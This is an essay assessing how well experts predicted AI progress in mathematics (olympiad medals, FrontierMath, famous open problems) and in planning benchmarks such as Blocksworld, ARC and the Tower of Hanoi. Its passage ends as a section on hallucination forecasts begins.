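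*Calabi-Yau at 50* (Yang-Hui He, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42 in 2024, a silver-medal score, and 35 in 2025, a gold-medal score. OpenAI also announced a score of 35 in July 2025, for an experimental reasoning model. The two men had borrowed their rules from a public challenge that required the winning system to be open source, and neither of the systems that scored 35 was. But Yudkowsky had excluded that condition in advance and required only that the technical capability exist by the end of 2025, so the event happened under his wording.

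Yudkowsky did better than Christiano, with a Brier score of 0.71 (if his estimate counts as exactly 16%) against 0.85, but he had not predicted gold either. Christiano had calculated beforehand that a gold medal would double Yudkowsky's credibility relative to his own, because it was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's numbers. Four years without one would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1. He added that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, and that it would be reasonable for others not to change their views much.

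Low estimates were common at the time, including among participants in a large forecasting tournament in 2022. But one commenter on Christiano's post guessed that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%, and an early trader on a prediction market about the question saw a price of 58%. It was easy to find people in 2022 who considered gold a serious possibility, though few of them had given a probability.

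### FrontierMath

By late 2024 the best models scored above 90% on MATH, and Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, released a much harder benchmark. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes hundreds of unpublished problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. A specialist typically needs hours or days to solve one. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly. Six leading models had plenty of time and could run code, but none solved more than 2% of the problems.

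The mathematician Terence Tao looked at some of the research-level problems in Epoch's benchmark. He thought that "in the near term", solving them without a real expert in the area would take a semi-expert such as a graduate student, perhaps working with an AI and algebra software. Yang-Hui He, who later wrote problems for the benchmark, recalls a general feeling at its launch that it would be "safe for years" and that models would not score above 5%.

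That expectation proved wrong within about six weeks. In December 2024 OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems. There was some reason to doubt this figure, since OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, owned 300 of its questions and had access to most of the solutions. But Yang-Hui He puts scores over the following months at 10% to 25%, and even the low end is twice the expected ceiling. The best score reached 40.7% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

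These percentages make the progress look more erratic than it was. A model that scores 2% solves one problem for every 49 it fails. At 40.7% it solves about two for every three it fails, and at 94% about sixteen for every one. The ratio of solved to failed problems grew about 34-fold in the fourteen months to the end of 2025 and about 23-fold in the nine months after that. It doubled about every three months at first and then about every two. Benjamin Todd, a writer who tracks AI forecasts, admits in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that he missed this pattern. He writes that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it like a rise from 10% to 12%. In August 2025 he predicted a score of 32% for the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most others on the same forecasting panel.

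Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, predicted the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025. Their median prediction was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Many of them had seen o3's result before answering, which helped a great deal. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, o3 had beaten the median prediction of those who answered before that result was known, a year early. Respondents extended the trend well once they had seen where it was going, which is much easier than foreseeing the jump.

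Epoch responded to the rising scores by commissioning a harder set called Tier 4. Thirty mathematicians, including Yang-Hui He, met in Berkeley in May 2025 to write problems that would challenge a professional. Each answer still had to be a single exact number, so that nobody would have to check a proof. One published example, by the number theorist Ken Ono, has an answer about seventy digits long, and most mathematicians outside his field could not follow the question. The best models scored close to zero in April 2025, about 10% in October, and about 90% by the summer of 2026.

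### Famous open problems

Every FrontierMath problem in these tiers has an answer its author already knows. Most experts expected unsolved problems to be much harder, and their forecasts for these were the furthest off.

In December 2024 more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered the fourth survey in a series that AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes. It asked when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a less pessimistic forecast from its experts, whose median was a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Their median for the end of 2027 was 10%, and Todd's own estimate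 was 7%.

Mathematicians gave shorter timelines than the surveyed AI researchers, but theirs were still too long. Around the time of FrontierMath's launch, Epoch AI asked Tao whether AI would do mathematical research unassisted within three or four years, and he answered, "I don't see that happening." Richard Borcherds, who like Tao has won a Fields Medal, guessed that AI would overtake people at research in about ten years. The boldest forecast came in 2020 from Christian Szegedy, a computer scientist, who observed that computers had beaten people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and predicted that they would surpass people at proving theorems by 2030. Yang-Hui He, who remembers that listeners took this as a joke because it extrapolated from two data points, now thinks the estimate was too cautious. Even so, the argument was weak, because the same reasoning could have produced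 many other dates.

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few public figures to forecast rapid progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd.

Three months later, OpenAI staff gave sceptics good reason to be suspicious by making a false claim about GPT-5. Kevin Weil, a vice-president at the company, announced on social media that the model had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The staff had relied on a website that lists Erdős's problems and marks many of them "open". Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the site, explained that this label meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found published solutions that he had missed. This was useful because some of the papers were old and obscure, but the model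 had not solved the problems itself. Weil deleted his post.

The verdict on Weil's claim is "wrong", and later successes don't change that, because he was describing something he said had already happened. Anyone at OpenAI could have caught the mistake by asking Bloom what "open" meant or by reading the papers the model had found. Real solutions followed within months. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, which introduced a benchmark of unsolved problems, cites several Erdős problems that AI systems had already solved, although it was hard to tell how much effort people had previously put into them.

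In 2026 AI began to solve problems that many mathematicians had worked on for decades.

| 2026 | Result | System |
|---|---|---|
| May | Counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946 | OpenAI model |
| July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions | Claude Fable |
| August | Ten open problems in one announcement | Internal OpenAI model |
| August | Proof that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure | Internal Claude model |
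| September | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about fluids | OpenAI model |
| October | Hundreds of results in one release | OpenAI model |
| November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also a Millennium problem | A mathematician working with Claude |

The survey's median of 2054 was therefore about 28 years too late. A median date does leave room for earlier success, so the typical respondent had not ruled this out, but AI solved a Millennium problem less than two years after the survey. Todd's 7% earns a Brier score of 0.86, and he calls his estimate "woefully off". Marcus's dismissal of Schmidt was wrong by October 2026 at the latest. So was Tao's answer to Epoch, at least if proving open results counts as research, because almost all of the October results came from a simple prompt to a model. (Counts of that release differ: Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*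 gives 377 results, while Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, gives 706.)

Forecasters kept underestimating progress even after the first of these results. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer she had decided that her prediction had failed. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) concedes that the case was more ambiguous than she had first assumed. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that a fair number of the more than 20 mathematicians a reporter spoke to in Philadelphia, around the time of OpenAI's August announcement, said AI had helped their research only in limited ways.

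### The Riemann hypothesis

Armstrong and colleagues gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a discovery whose date is hard to predict. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. The zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out.

Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the summer of 2026 and failed. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that it instead improved a bound on the share of zeros that lie on the critical line. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* fairly reported that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. The October release included two proofs of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that confines the zeros to a narrower strip. Quanta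 Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that within two weeks human experts understood how the result was proved, which is not the case for most recent AI proofs.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis. The proof, which he had found with Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on it and confirmed the next day that it was valid. Mathematicians are also working through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

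Shortly before this, Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. They made that estimate after Navier–Stokes was solved, so they already knew that AI could solve a problem of this class.

According to Quanta Magazine, Alpöge and Claude made repeated attempts at the proof, and Alpöge's expertise played a major role. His involvement matters for claims about what models can do on their own, but much less for forecasts such as Tao's, which allowed for human help.

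### Litt's bet

In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician known for pushing back against hype, made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, one of the creators of FrontierMath. Litt bet that by 2030 AI would not be able to autonomously write math papers as good as the best few of 2025, at a cost similar to that of human experts. He would judge the papers himself, and he offered odds of 3 to 1, which made sense only if he was at least 75% sure of winning.

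In February 2026, before any of the results in the table, Litt wrote "I now expect to lose this bet" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026). The verdict is "still open" because the bet runs until 2030 and its conditions on cost and autonomy are strict. The Riemann proof would probably not settle it, because Alpöge took part in the work. Some of the October results might, if Litt judged them good enough and OpenAI showed that they were cheap enough. His bet is still a useful example because he named a deadline, a standard and his odds, and he said publicly that he expected to lose once the evidence changed, four years before the deadline.

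### Why experts expected a wide gap

The mathematicians who spoke to Epoch in 2024 gave several reasons for expecting research to be much harder for AI than exercises. One was a shortage of examples. Tao said that in many research areas only about a dozen papers contain the relevant ideas. Another was that very little is published about failed approaches, although graduate students learn by trying them and hearing from a supervisor why they fail. Tao thought the models of the time were terrible at learning from a failed attempt.

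These were accurate descriptions of models that learned mainly from existing text. Reinforcement learning then let models make and learn from their own failed attempts. Epoch AI raised this possibility in its write-up and noted that none of the mathematicians had mentioned it. The mathematicians knew what research required, but the forecast also depended on how developers would train the next models, which was outside their field. The AI researchers whose median forecast was 2054 had less excuse, since OpenAI had released o1, its first reasoning model, three months before the survey.

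Yang-Hui He credits the progress to several changes that matured together. Developers could reward a model for answers that a program had checked, without human graders. Models could use far more computing power on each question and run other software, including Lean. Several models could also work together, with one looking for errors in another's proof.

Automatic checking matters because it lets an unreliable model solve an open problem. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a proof on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, and a proof checker can discard the failures. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may repeat the same mistake, so this overstates the benefit. Still, it shows why watching a model fail was a poor guide to whether it could solve a problem. On Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch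 After Hours*, Litt said that models' ideas about deep open problems were "almost always sort of nonsense", but a model whose ideas are almost always bad can still solve one.

Experts also seem to have overestimated how many famous problems needed a wholly new idea. Tao said in March 2026 that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because its proof would surely require either new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. A model trained on the literature of every area is well placed to find such connections. The counterexample to the unit distance conjecture used methods from algebraic number theory that specialists in that kind of problem did not usually use. One number theorist said that the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains basically all the number theory of the past 50 years. Nobody yet understands that proof well enough to say whether it also contains something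 fundamentally new.

Todd had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and "genuinely novel insights", and part of that gap still exists. In 2026 Epoch collected 49 unsolved problems and had mathematicians grade their importance in advance. By the autumn, models that scored about 90% on Tier 4 had solved five of them without human help and helped to solve another five. These problems are a much harder test than Tier 4, because people had already tried and failed to solve them, and a few may be close to impossible. But the drop from about 90% to about 20% is a reason to doubt Yang-Hui He's conclusion from the Tier 4 scores that AI can now solve a typical well-defined research problem 90% of the time.

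Mathematicians who still see limits now point to different ones. In *Daniel Litt: The Mathematician's Guide to AI*, an interview from September 2026, Litt argued that models struggle with intuition, building theories and finding the right questions. In 2023, Yang-Hui He and his colleagues had proposed a test, named after the number theorist Bryan Birch, of whether an AI can find such questions. To pass, an AI must produce, without human guidance, a precise conjecture that is interesting enough for mathematicians to work on. By Yang-Hui He's account, no major conjecture had passed by the autumn of 2026. The closest was a pattern in elliptic curves, called murmurations, that he and three colleagues found with the help of machine learning. Number theorists are still working on it, but it fails the test because the researchers guided the search.

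## 2023 to 2025: claims that language models cannot reason or plan

While models were improving at mathematics, several computer scientists argued that the models got their correct answers mostly from memory and would fail at problems unlike any they had seen. Many of the tests involved planning, which in AI research means finding a series of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Planning is a good test because a program can check every step of a plan, and researchers can generate as many new problems as they like.

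### Kambhampati's block-stacking tests

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Subbarao Kambhampati, a leading critic, called language models "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model is a much simpler program that predicts each word from the few words before it. Kambhampati accepted that language models could often answer reasoning problems from memory and pattern finding, but he called this faking and asked whether they could do "principled reasoning".

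His group at Arizona State University had already built a benchmark to tell the two apart. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) used problems from Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in planning research. The prompt describes stacks of blocks and four actions: picking a block up from the table, putting it down, stacking it on another block and unstacking it. In one example, a red block sits on a blue one and a yellow block on an orange one, and the goal is to get the orange block onto the red. The shortest plan has four steps: unstack the yellow block, put it down, pick up the orange block and stack it on the red. GPT-4's plan had six steps because it also moved the red block to the table unnecessarily, but it counted as a success because it worked.

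Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with unrelated words in place of the names of the actions and conditions. The logic doesn't change, so ordinary planning software does equally well on both. A model that works from the stated rules should also do about equally well, while one that relies on having read about stacking blocks should do much worse on the renamed version.

In September 2024 Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, published scores on 600 problems with three to five blocks. These are the results for prompts that contained no worked example:

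| System | Solved, plain names | Solved, disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 |
| Fast Downward (planning software) | 600 | 600 |

A worked example raised GPT-4's score on the disguised problems only to 26. When the prompt explained what each disguised word stood for, GPT-4 still solved only 10% of them. Language models are good at translation, so this is strong evidence that GPT-4 wasn't solving the plain problems by reasoning from the rules. Kambhampati was right about the models of 2023 and early 2024.

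OpenAI's o1-preview, released a week before these tests, did better than earlier models but still had clear weaknesses. Its score fell to 37% when the disguise used random strings of characters. It solved 24% of 110 larger problems with plain names, which needed at least 20 steps. Valmeekam and colleagues also altered 100 problems so that no plan could work. The model recognised 27 of these as impossible, returned an empty plan for 19 and gave a complete but useless plan for the other 54. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports a similar drop for o1-preview on package-delivery problems, from 94% solved with plain names to 52% with disguised ones.

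### Whether a reasoning model is a language model

Kambhampati's group did not accept o1's scores as a refutation. They called o1 a "Large Reasoning Model" and wrote that it was "fundamentally different in nature from previous LLMs". OpenAI had published few details about how o1 worked. The group's best guess was that reinforcement learning had taught it which written steps lead to solutions, perhaps with some extra search as it answered.

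OpenAI's own descriptions of o1 supported both sides. The company restarted its version numbers at 1 to mark a new level of ability, but its announcement, quoted in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), called o1 "a new large language model trained with reinforcement learning".

DeepSeek's R1 then gave outsiders a reasoning model they could inspect. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who blogs as antirez, pointed out that R1 predicts one token (a word or part of a word) after another, like the models the critics had dismissed, and has no separate component for symbolic reasoning. He also mentioned a project that got a model to reason through fairly hard mathematics with only about 1,000 examples. He thought this suggested that ordinary training on text had already produced most of what reasoning requires. He accused the critics of changing their terminology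 to look less wrong.

*Position* (2025), a later paper from Kambhampati's group, describes the new models in a way that makes it hard to argue that they differ fundamentally from earlier language models. It says that developers get the model to do more work before answering. They also have it attempt artificial problems during training and adjust it using the attempts that end in a verified solution. Both are changes to how people train and run a language model. The paper expresses doubt that the written working leads logically to the answer, but a plan can be correct even if the working is not.

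The broad claim that language models cannot plan is therefore wrong. Kambhampati's reply narrows it to models that have learned only to predict text and follow instructions, and good evidence supports this version. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp gave several generations of models 360 newly generated planning problems. GPT-4.1, one of OpenAI's last major models without built-in reasoning, solved 20 of them, and none when the names in the problems were random strings. GPT-5 solved 205, and 152 with the random strings.

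The narrower claim is still open, because somebody could build a conventional model that plans well. It's also much less useful as a warning about what AI can't do. A reader told in March 2024 that language models could not plan needed to know that developers might fix this within months by training the same kind of model differently.

### Newport's argument from architecture

The computer scientist Cal Newport (2024) argued in *Can an A.I. Make Plans?*, an article for *The New Yorker*, that language models fail at planning because they can't simulate the future. In *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters*, a blog post about the article, he went further and wrote that no language model of GPT-4's kind "will ever be able to" plan. He blamed their architectures, which he called "static and feedforward, incapable of recurrence or iteration", and said that neither greater size nor more intense training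 would help.

One of Newport's examples was the equation 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92. Researchers at Microsoft had asked GPT-4 to change one number on the left so that the total became 106, and it gave a wrong answer. He thought that people solve this by imagining what happens to the total as the number of sevens goes up.

Newport's premise is true of a single token. The network produces each token by passing information once, in one direction, through a fixed series of layers. But the software then adds that token to the input and runs the network again, so a model can use what it has already written and spread a calculation over many passes. It can write that 8 × 8 is 64, then that 106 − 64 is 42, and then that 42 ÷ 7 is 6, which gives the answer 7 × 6 + 8 × 8 = 106.

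The loop allows much longer calculations. A network with 100 layers can carry out at most 100 operations in sequence before it produces a token. If it writes 1,000 tokens of working, each of which can depend on the ones before, it can carry out up to 100,000 operations in sequence. The model can also write down a plan, check it, reject it and try another, which is the kind of iteration Newport said the architecture ruled out. One of his readers explained the loop in a comment under the post, and researchers had been publishing on step-by-step prompting since 2022.

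The loop only shows that planning is possible for such a network. GPT-4 had the same loop and still stacked blocks badly, because its training had not taught it to use written working well. Reinforcement learning did much more to teach this skill. On the disguised block problems, o1-preview wrote more working when the shortest solution was longer, which is consistent with the working being helpful. Newport was wrong to say "ever", because o1-preview solved 98% of the plain block problems six months after his article. He had listed block stacking among the tasks beyond GPT-4.

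### Chollet and the ARC puzzles

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made a more careful argument. He had created a set of puzzles called ARC, later renamed ARC-AGI-1, that memory should not help with. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, which involves only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Chollet said that ordinary people averaged about 85%. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

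In June 2024 Chollet explained these low scores to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*. He said that a language model stores a huge number of small solution procedures and retrieves one that fits the problem. This works if the model has stored a suitable procedure, and bigger models store more of them. But a new ARC puzzle requires the solver to create a new procedure on the spot, which he regarded as real intelligence. When Patel asked whether the biggest model in a year's time might score 80%, Chollet said he was "pretty skeptical" but that it could happen.

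He also described an exception, a small model built by Jack Cole that had scored 35% because it kept learning during the test by adjusting its parameters for each puzzle. Without that, it would have scored 1% or 2%. Chollet concluded that the main obstacle was that models' parameters normally stay fixed while they answer. *Francois Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning* quotes a similar statement, in which he exempts models that learn as they go or run inside a search loop.

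OpenAI's o3 passed the 80% mark in six months. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), it scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private puzzles with six attempts at each, and 87.5% with 1,024. Chollet's forecast was wrong, although he had stated it with modest confidence. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, which may have helped. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version.

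Chollet accepted the result at once. In ARC Prize's analysis, he called it a genuine breakthrough and wrote, "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3." He also thought it confirmed his theory. He believed o3 searched through many possible lines of written reasoning, perhaps with a second model to judge them, and so could build new procedures instead of retrieving old ones. He admitted that he was speculating, because OpenAI had not disclosed how o3 worked.

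He stated his exception publicly before the result, which makes his defence stronger than if he had drawn the distinction afterwards. He was also right that making GPT-4 bigger would not have been enough. But he went too far when he wrote that o3 proved "architecture is everything", since R1 soon showed that a model with an ordinary architecture can learn to reason at length.

In the same analysis, he also predicted that the cost would fall quickly. The 87.5% score had cost about $4,560 per puzzle, when a person would solve one for about $5. Within two years, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88% for 67 cents per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. He further predicted that researchers could still write puzzles that people find easy and models find hard, and that o3 might score below 30% on the next version.

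This version, ARC-AGI-2, did prove harder for models. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that the best commercial model had scored 37.6% on it and that a system that repeatedly refined Gemini 3 Pro's answers had scored 54%. In 2026, Opus 4.8 scored 72%.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in May 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in a standard setup in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's software, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

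The foundation had also predicted that models would need more moves than people to work out each game. In OpenAI's setup, Astra used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes Mike Knoop, who founded the prize with Chollet, as still writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The games have fixed rules and clear endings, which real work often lacks. But the gap between the two scores measures a current weakness, since Astra did much worse when it had to decide for itself what to write down and remember.

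### GSM-Symbolic

In the June 2024 interview, Patel pointed out that models scored about 95% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic word problems. Chollet dismissed the benchmark as a test of memorization. That October, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this idea in the paper *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 of the GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. A model that had only memorized the originals should do badly on the new versions.

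Most models did somewhat worse, but GPT-4o's score hardly changed. Scores fell much more when the researchers added a remark that sounded relevant but made no difference to the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

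Adding irrelevant details to the problems cut scores by as much as 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data and can't do genuine logical reasoning. These mistakes do look like copying, because every number matters in most school problems. But o1-preview lost less than a fifth of its score, which suggests that the weakness shrinks with training. The results also can't show that every mistake came from copying, since irrelevant details sometimes mislead people too, and the paper did not test any people.

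### The Tower of Hanoi

Some of the same Apple researchers then tested models on puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) used the Tower of Hanoi, a river-crossing puzzle, a checker-swapping puzzle and a version of Blocksworld. The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek's R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, V3. They also tested o3-mini. Each model got 25 tries at each size of puzzle.

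Conventional models matched or beat reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Close to that size, the reasoning models also began to write out less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models had not developed general problem-solving abilities, and suggested that current methods might be running into "fundamental barriers".

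Much of the argument that followed was about the Tower of Hanoi. The player has three pegs and n discs of different sizes, stacked on one peg with the largest at the bottom, and has to move the whole stack to another peg. Only one disc may move at a time, and no disc may rest on a smaller one. To free the largest disc, the player first has to move the other n − 1 discs to the spare peg, and then has to move them again to put them on top of it. If T(n) is the smallest number of moves, then

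T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1.

Ten discs need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767.

Critics objected that the models' 64,000-token output limit left too little room to write the answer. If each move takes about ten tokens, a 15-disc solution needs about 330,000 tokens, so no model could have written it in full, however well it reasoned. The limit leaves room for 12 discs (4,095 moves) but not 13. Models were also told in the prompt to include the complete list of moves in their working, and writing the list twice would reduce the maximum to 11 discs.

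This objection is correct for the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those with more than 12 discs. But it doesn't explain why accuracy collapsed at seven or eight discs, which need only 127 or 255 moves. With eight discs, the first illegal or wrong move typically came around move 40.

Another possible explanation is that occasional slips add up over a long list of moves. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it completes ten discs only 36% of the time. But a constant rate of slips doesn't fit Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results well. It was nearly perfect with five discs, which need 31 moves. If that means it succeeded in 90% of attempts, the same rate of slips would let it complete eight discs about 42% of the time, yet Shojaee and colleagues found almost no correct solutions in its working at that size. They also removed the randomness from R1's choice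 of tokens, and its accuracy still collapsed.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a different test, in which several models wrote a short program to print the solution for 15 discs. Nearly all the programs were correct. The paper presents this as proof that the models could reason about the puzzle and had only struggled to write out thousands of moves. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the standard program is probably in the training data, so a model can write it from memory. They wanted to measure whether models could carry out a procedure, and including the procedure in the prompt had not helped with either the discs or the less familiar checkers puzzle.

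Both sides are partly right. A company that needs a Tower of Hanoi solution should let the model write a program, so a test that forbids this is a poor measure of how useful the model is. But some tasks have no known program, and the model has to keep track of a changing situation itself. The 2025 models were bad at this in some surprisingly small puzzles.

The river-crossing results had a worse flaw. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, but Shojaee and colleagues originally counted models as failing when they didn't find one. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) criticises the design for this reason. Shojaee and colleagues have dropped these cases too. They point out that accuracy had usually collapsed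 by three pairs, where the puzzle can be solved in 11 moves but Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually went wrong after about four.

It's odd that the same model could make more than 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that it had seen many Tower of Hanoi solutions in training and few river crossings. The *Comment* says river crossings are harder, because they require comparing several options and looking ahead, while the next move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since the puzzle with the simpler rule is also the more famous one.

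The results in "The Illusion of Thinking" for Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 discs and river crossing with up to five pairs still accurately describe models from early 2025. Its suggestion of fundamental barriers cannot be scored as right or wrong, because the paper did not specify what size of puzzle would remain out of reach or for how long. It also treated failures in particular models as evidence of a possible limit on the whole approach, as critics of GPT-3 had done in 2020.

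### Planning scores in 2026

Corrêa and colleagues have since added Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, to their planning study. The updated study gives the clearest measure of how much of the criticism still applies. Its problems are far harder than those in PlanBench, and some involve hundreds of blocks and need more than 1,000 steps. The models couldn't use tools, and a program checked every plan.

| System | Solved out of 360, plain names | Solved out of 360, random names |
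|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best planning software | 234 | 234 |

The length of a plan is no longer much of a barrier in itself. The models produced several correct plans of more than 200 steps, whereas o1-preview had struggled with plans of 20 to 40. GPT-5 produced a correct plan of 1,729 steps, longer than the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs, though it was for controlling a lift, which is a fairly repetitive task.

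Disguising the names still lowers scores, though much less than it did. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 6% fewer problems when random strings replaced the names, and GPT-5 solved about 26% fewer. Gemini's working shows that it often recognised the underlying puzzle in four of the eight types of problem, so some of its success may come from familiarity. In the other four it never recognised the puzzle, yet its score fell only from 141 to 134, so memory of particular puzzles can't explain most of its success there.

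Models still trail planning software on some types of problem. The software solved all 45 lift problems, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36. On problems about planetary rovers, the best program solved 34 and Gemini solved 16. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any plan that worked, and they note that conventional software still has a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plan. Conventional software also guarantees that its plans are correct and often finds them in seconds on one processor, while the models need clusters of expensive chips.

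Results also vary a lot between leading models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested two newer models without tools on Mystery Blocksworld. Gemini-3-flash solved 97%, but GPT-5.4 solved only 33%, fewer than o1-preview had in 2024. The marking may explain part of this, because another language model compared each plan with a reference solution and could have rejected a correct but different plan. GPT-5.4 may also have been set to write less reasoning. When GPT-5.4 instead translated each problem into a formal language and passed it to planning software, it solved all of them. Kambhampati's group had recommended this kind of combination in 2024, and it is still the safer choice when a plan has to be correct.

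## 2023 to 2026: claims that hallucinations and jailbreaks would soon be solved

Most failed predictions about mathematics and planning underestimated the models, but those about reliability more often overestimated them. In 2023 and 2024, several people who built or funded AI systems said that models would soon stop making things up, or that users would soon be unable to trick them into giving dangerous help. Both problems have since shrunk, but developers have solved neither.

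### The optimists on hallucination

In early 2023, shortly before GPT-4 came out, the journalist Craig Smith told Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that ChatGPT had credited him with awards he never won. Sutskever hoped to fix such errors with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer. HackerNoon's *An Interview with Ilya Sutskever, Co-Founder of OpenAI* quotes him as seeing "quite a high chance" that this method could "address hallucinations completely". He thought a model already learns what it needs to know about the world by predicting text, so the extra training only has to teach it never to make things up. He set no deadline, but said "we will find out pretty soon".

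OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, published that March, gave a reason for doubt. GPT-4's confidence in its answers to a multiple-choice exam closely matched how often they were right before the extra training, but matched much less closely afterwards. A model needs this calibration to decline questions it would probably get wrong, and the type of training Sutskever was counting on seemed to have damaged it.

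Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a timeline when he visited India in June 2023. Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist who uses AI to invent recipes, told him that a hallucinated ingredient was a serious problem. Fortune (2023) reports that Altman expected OpenAI to greatly reduce the problem of hallucinations in "a year and a half, two years", and thought people would no longer be talking about them by then.

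The same month, Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, posted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Eliezer Yudkowsky replied, "Bet?" Gary Marcus said he had already offered to bet $25,000 and had received no answer. Crovitz's *AI gets accurate* also quotes a later post in which Marcus complained that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" as still making mistakes 20% of the time.

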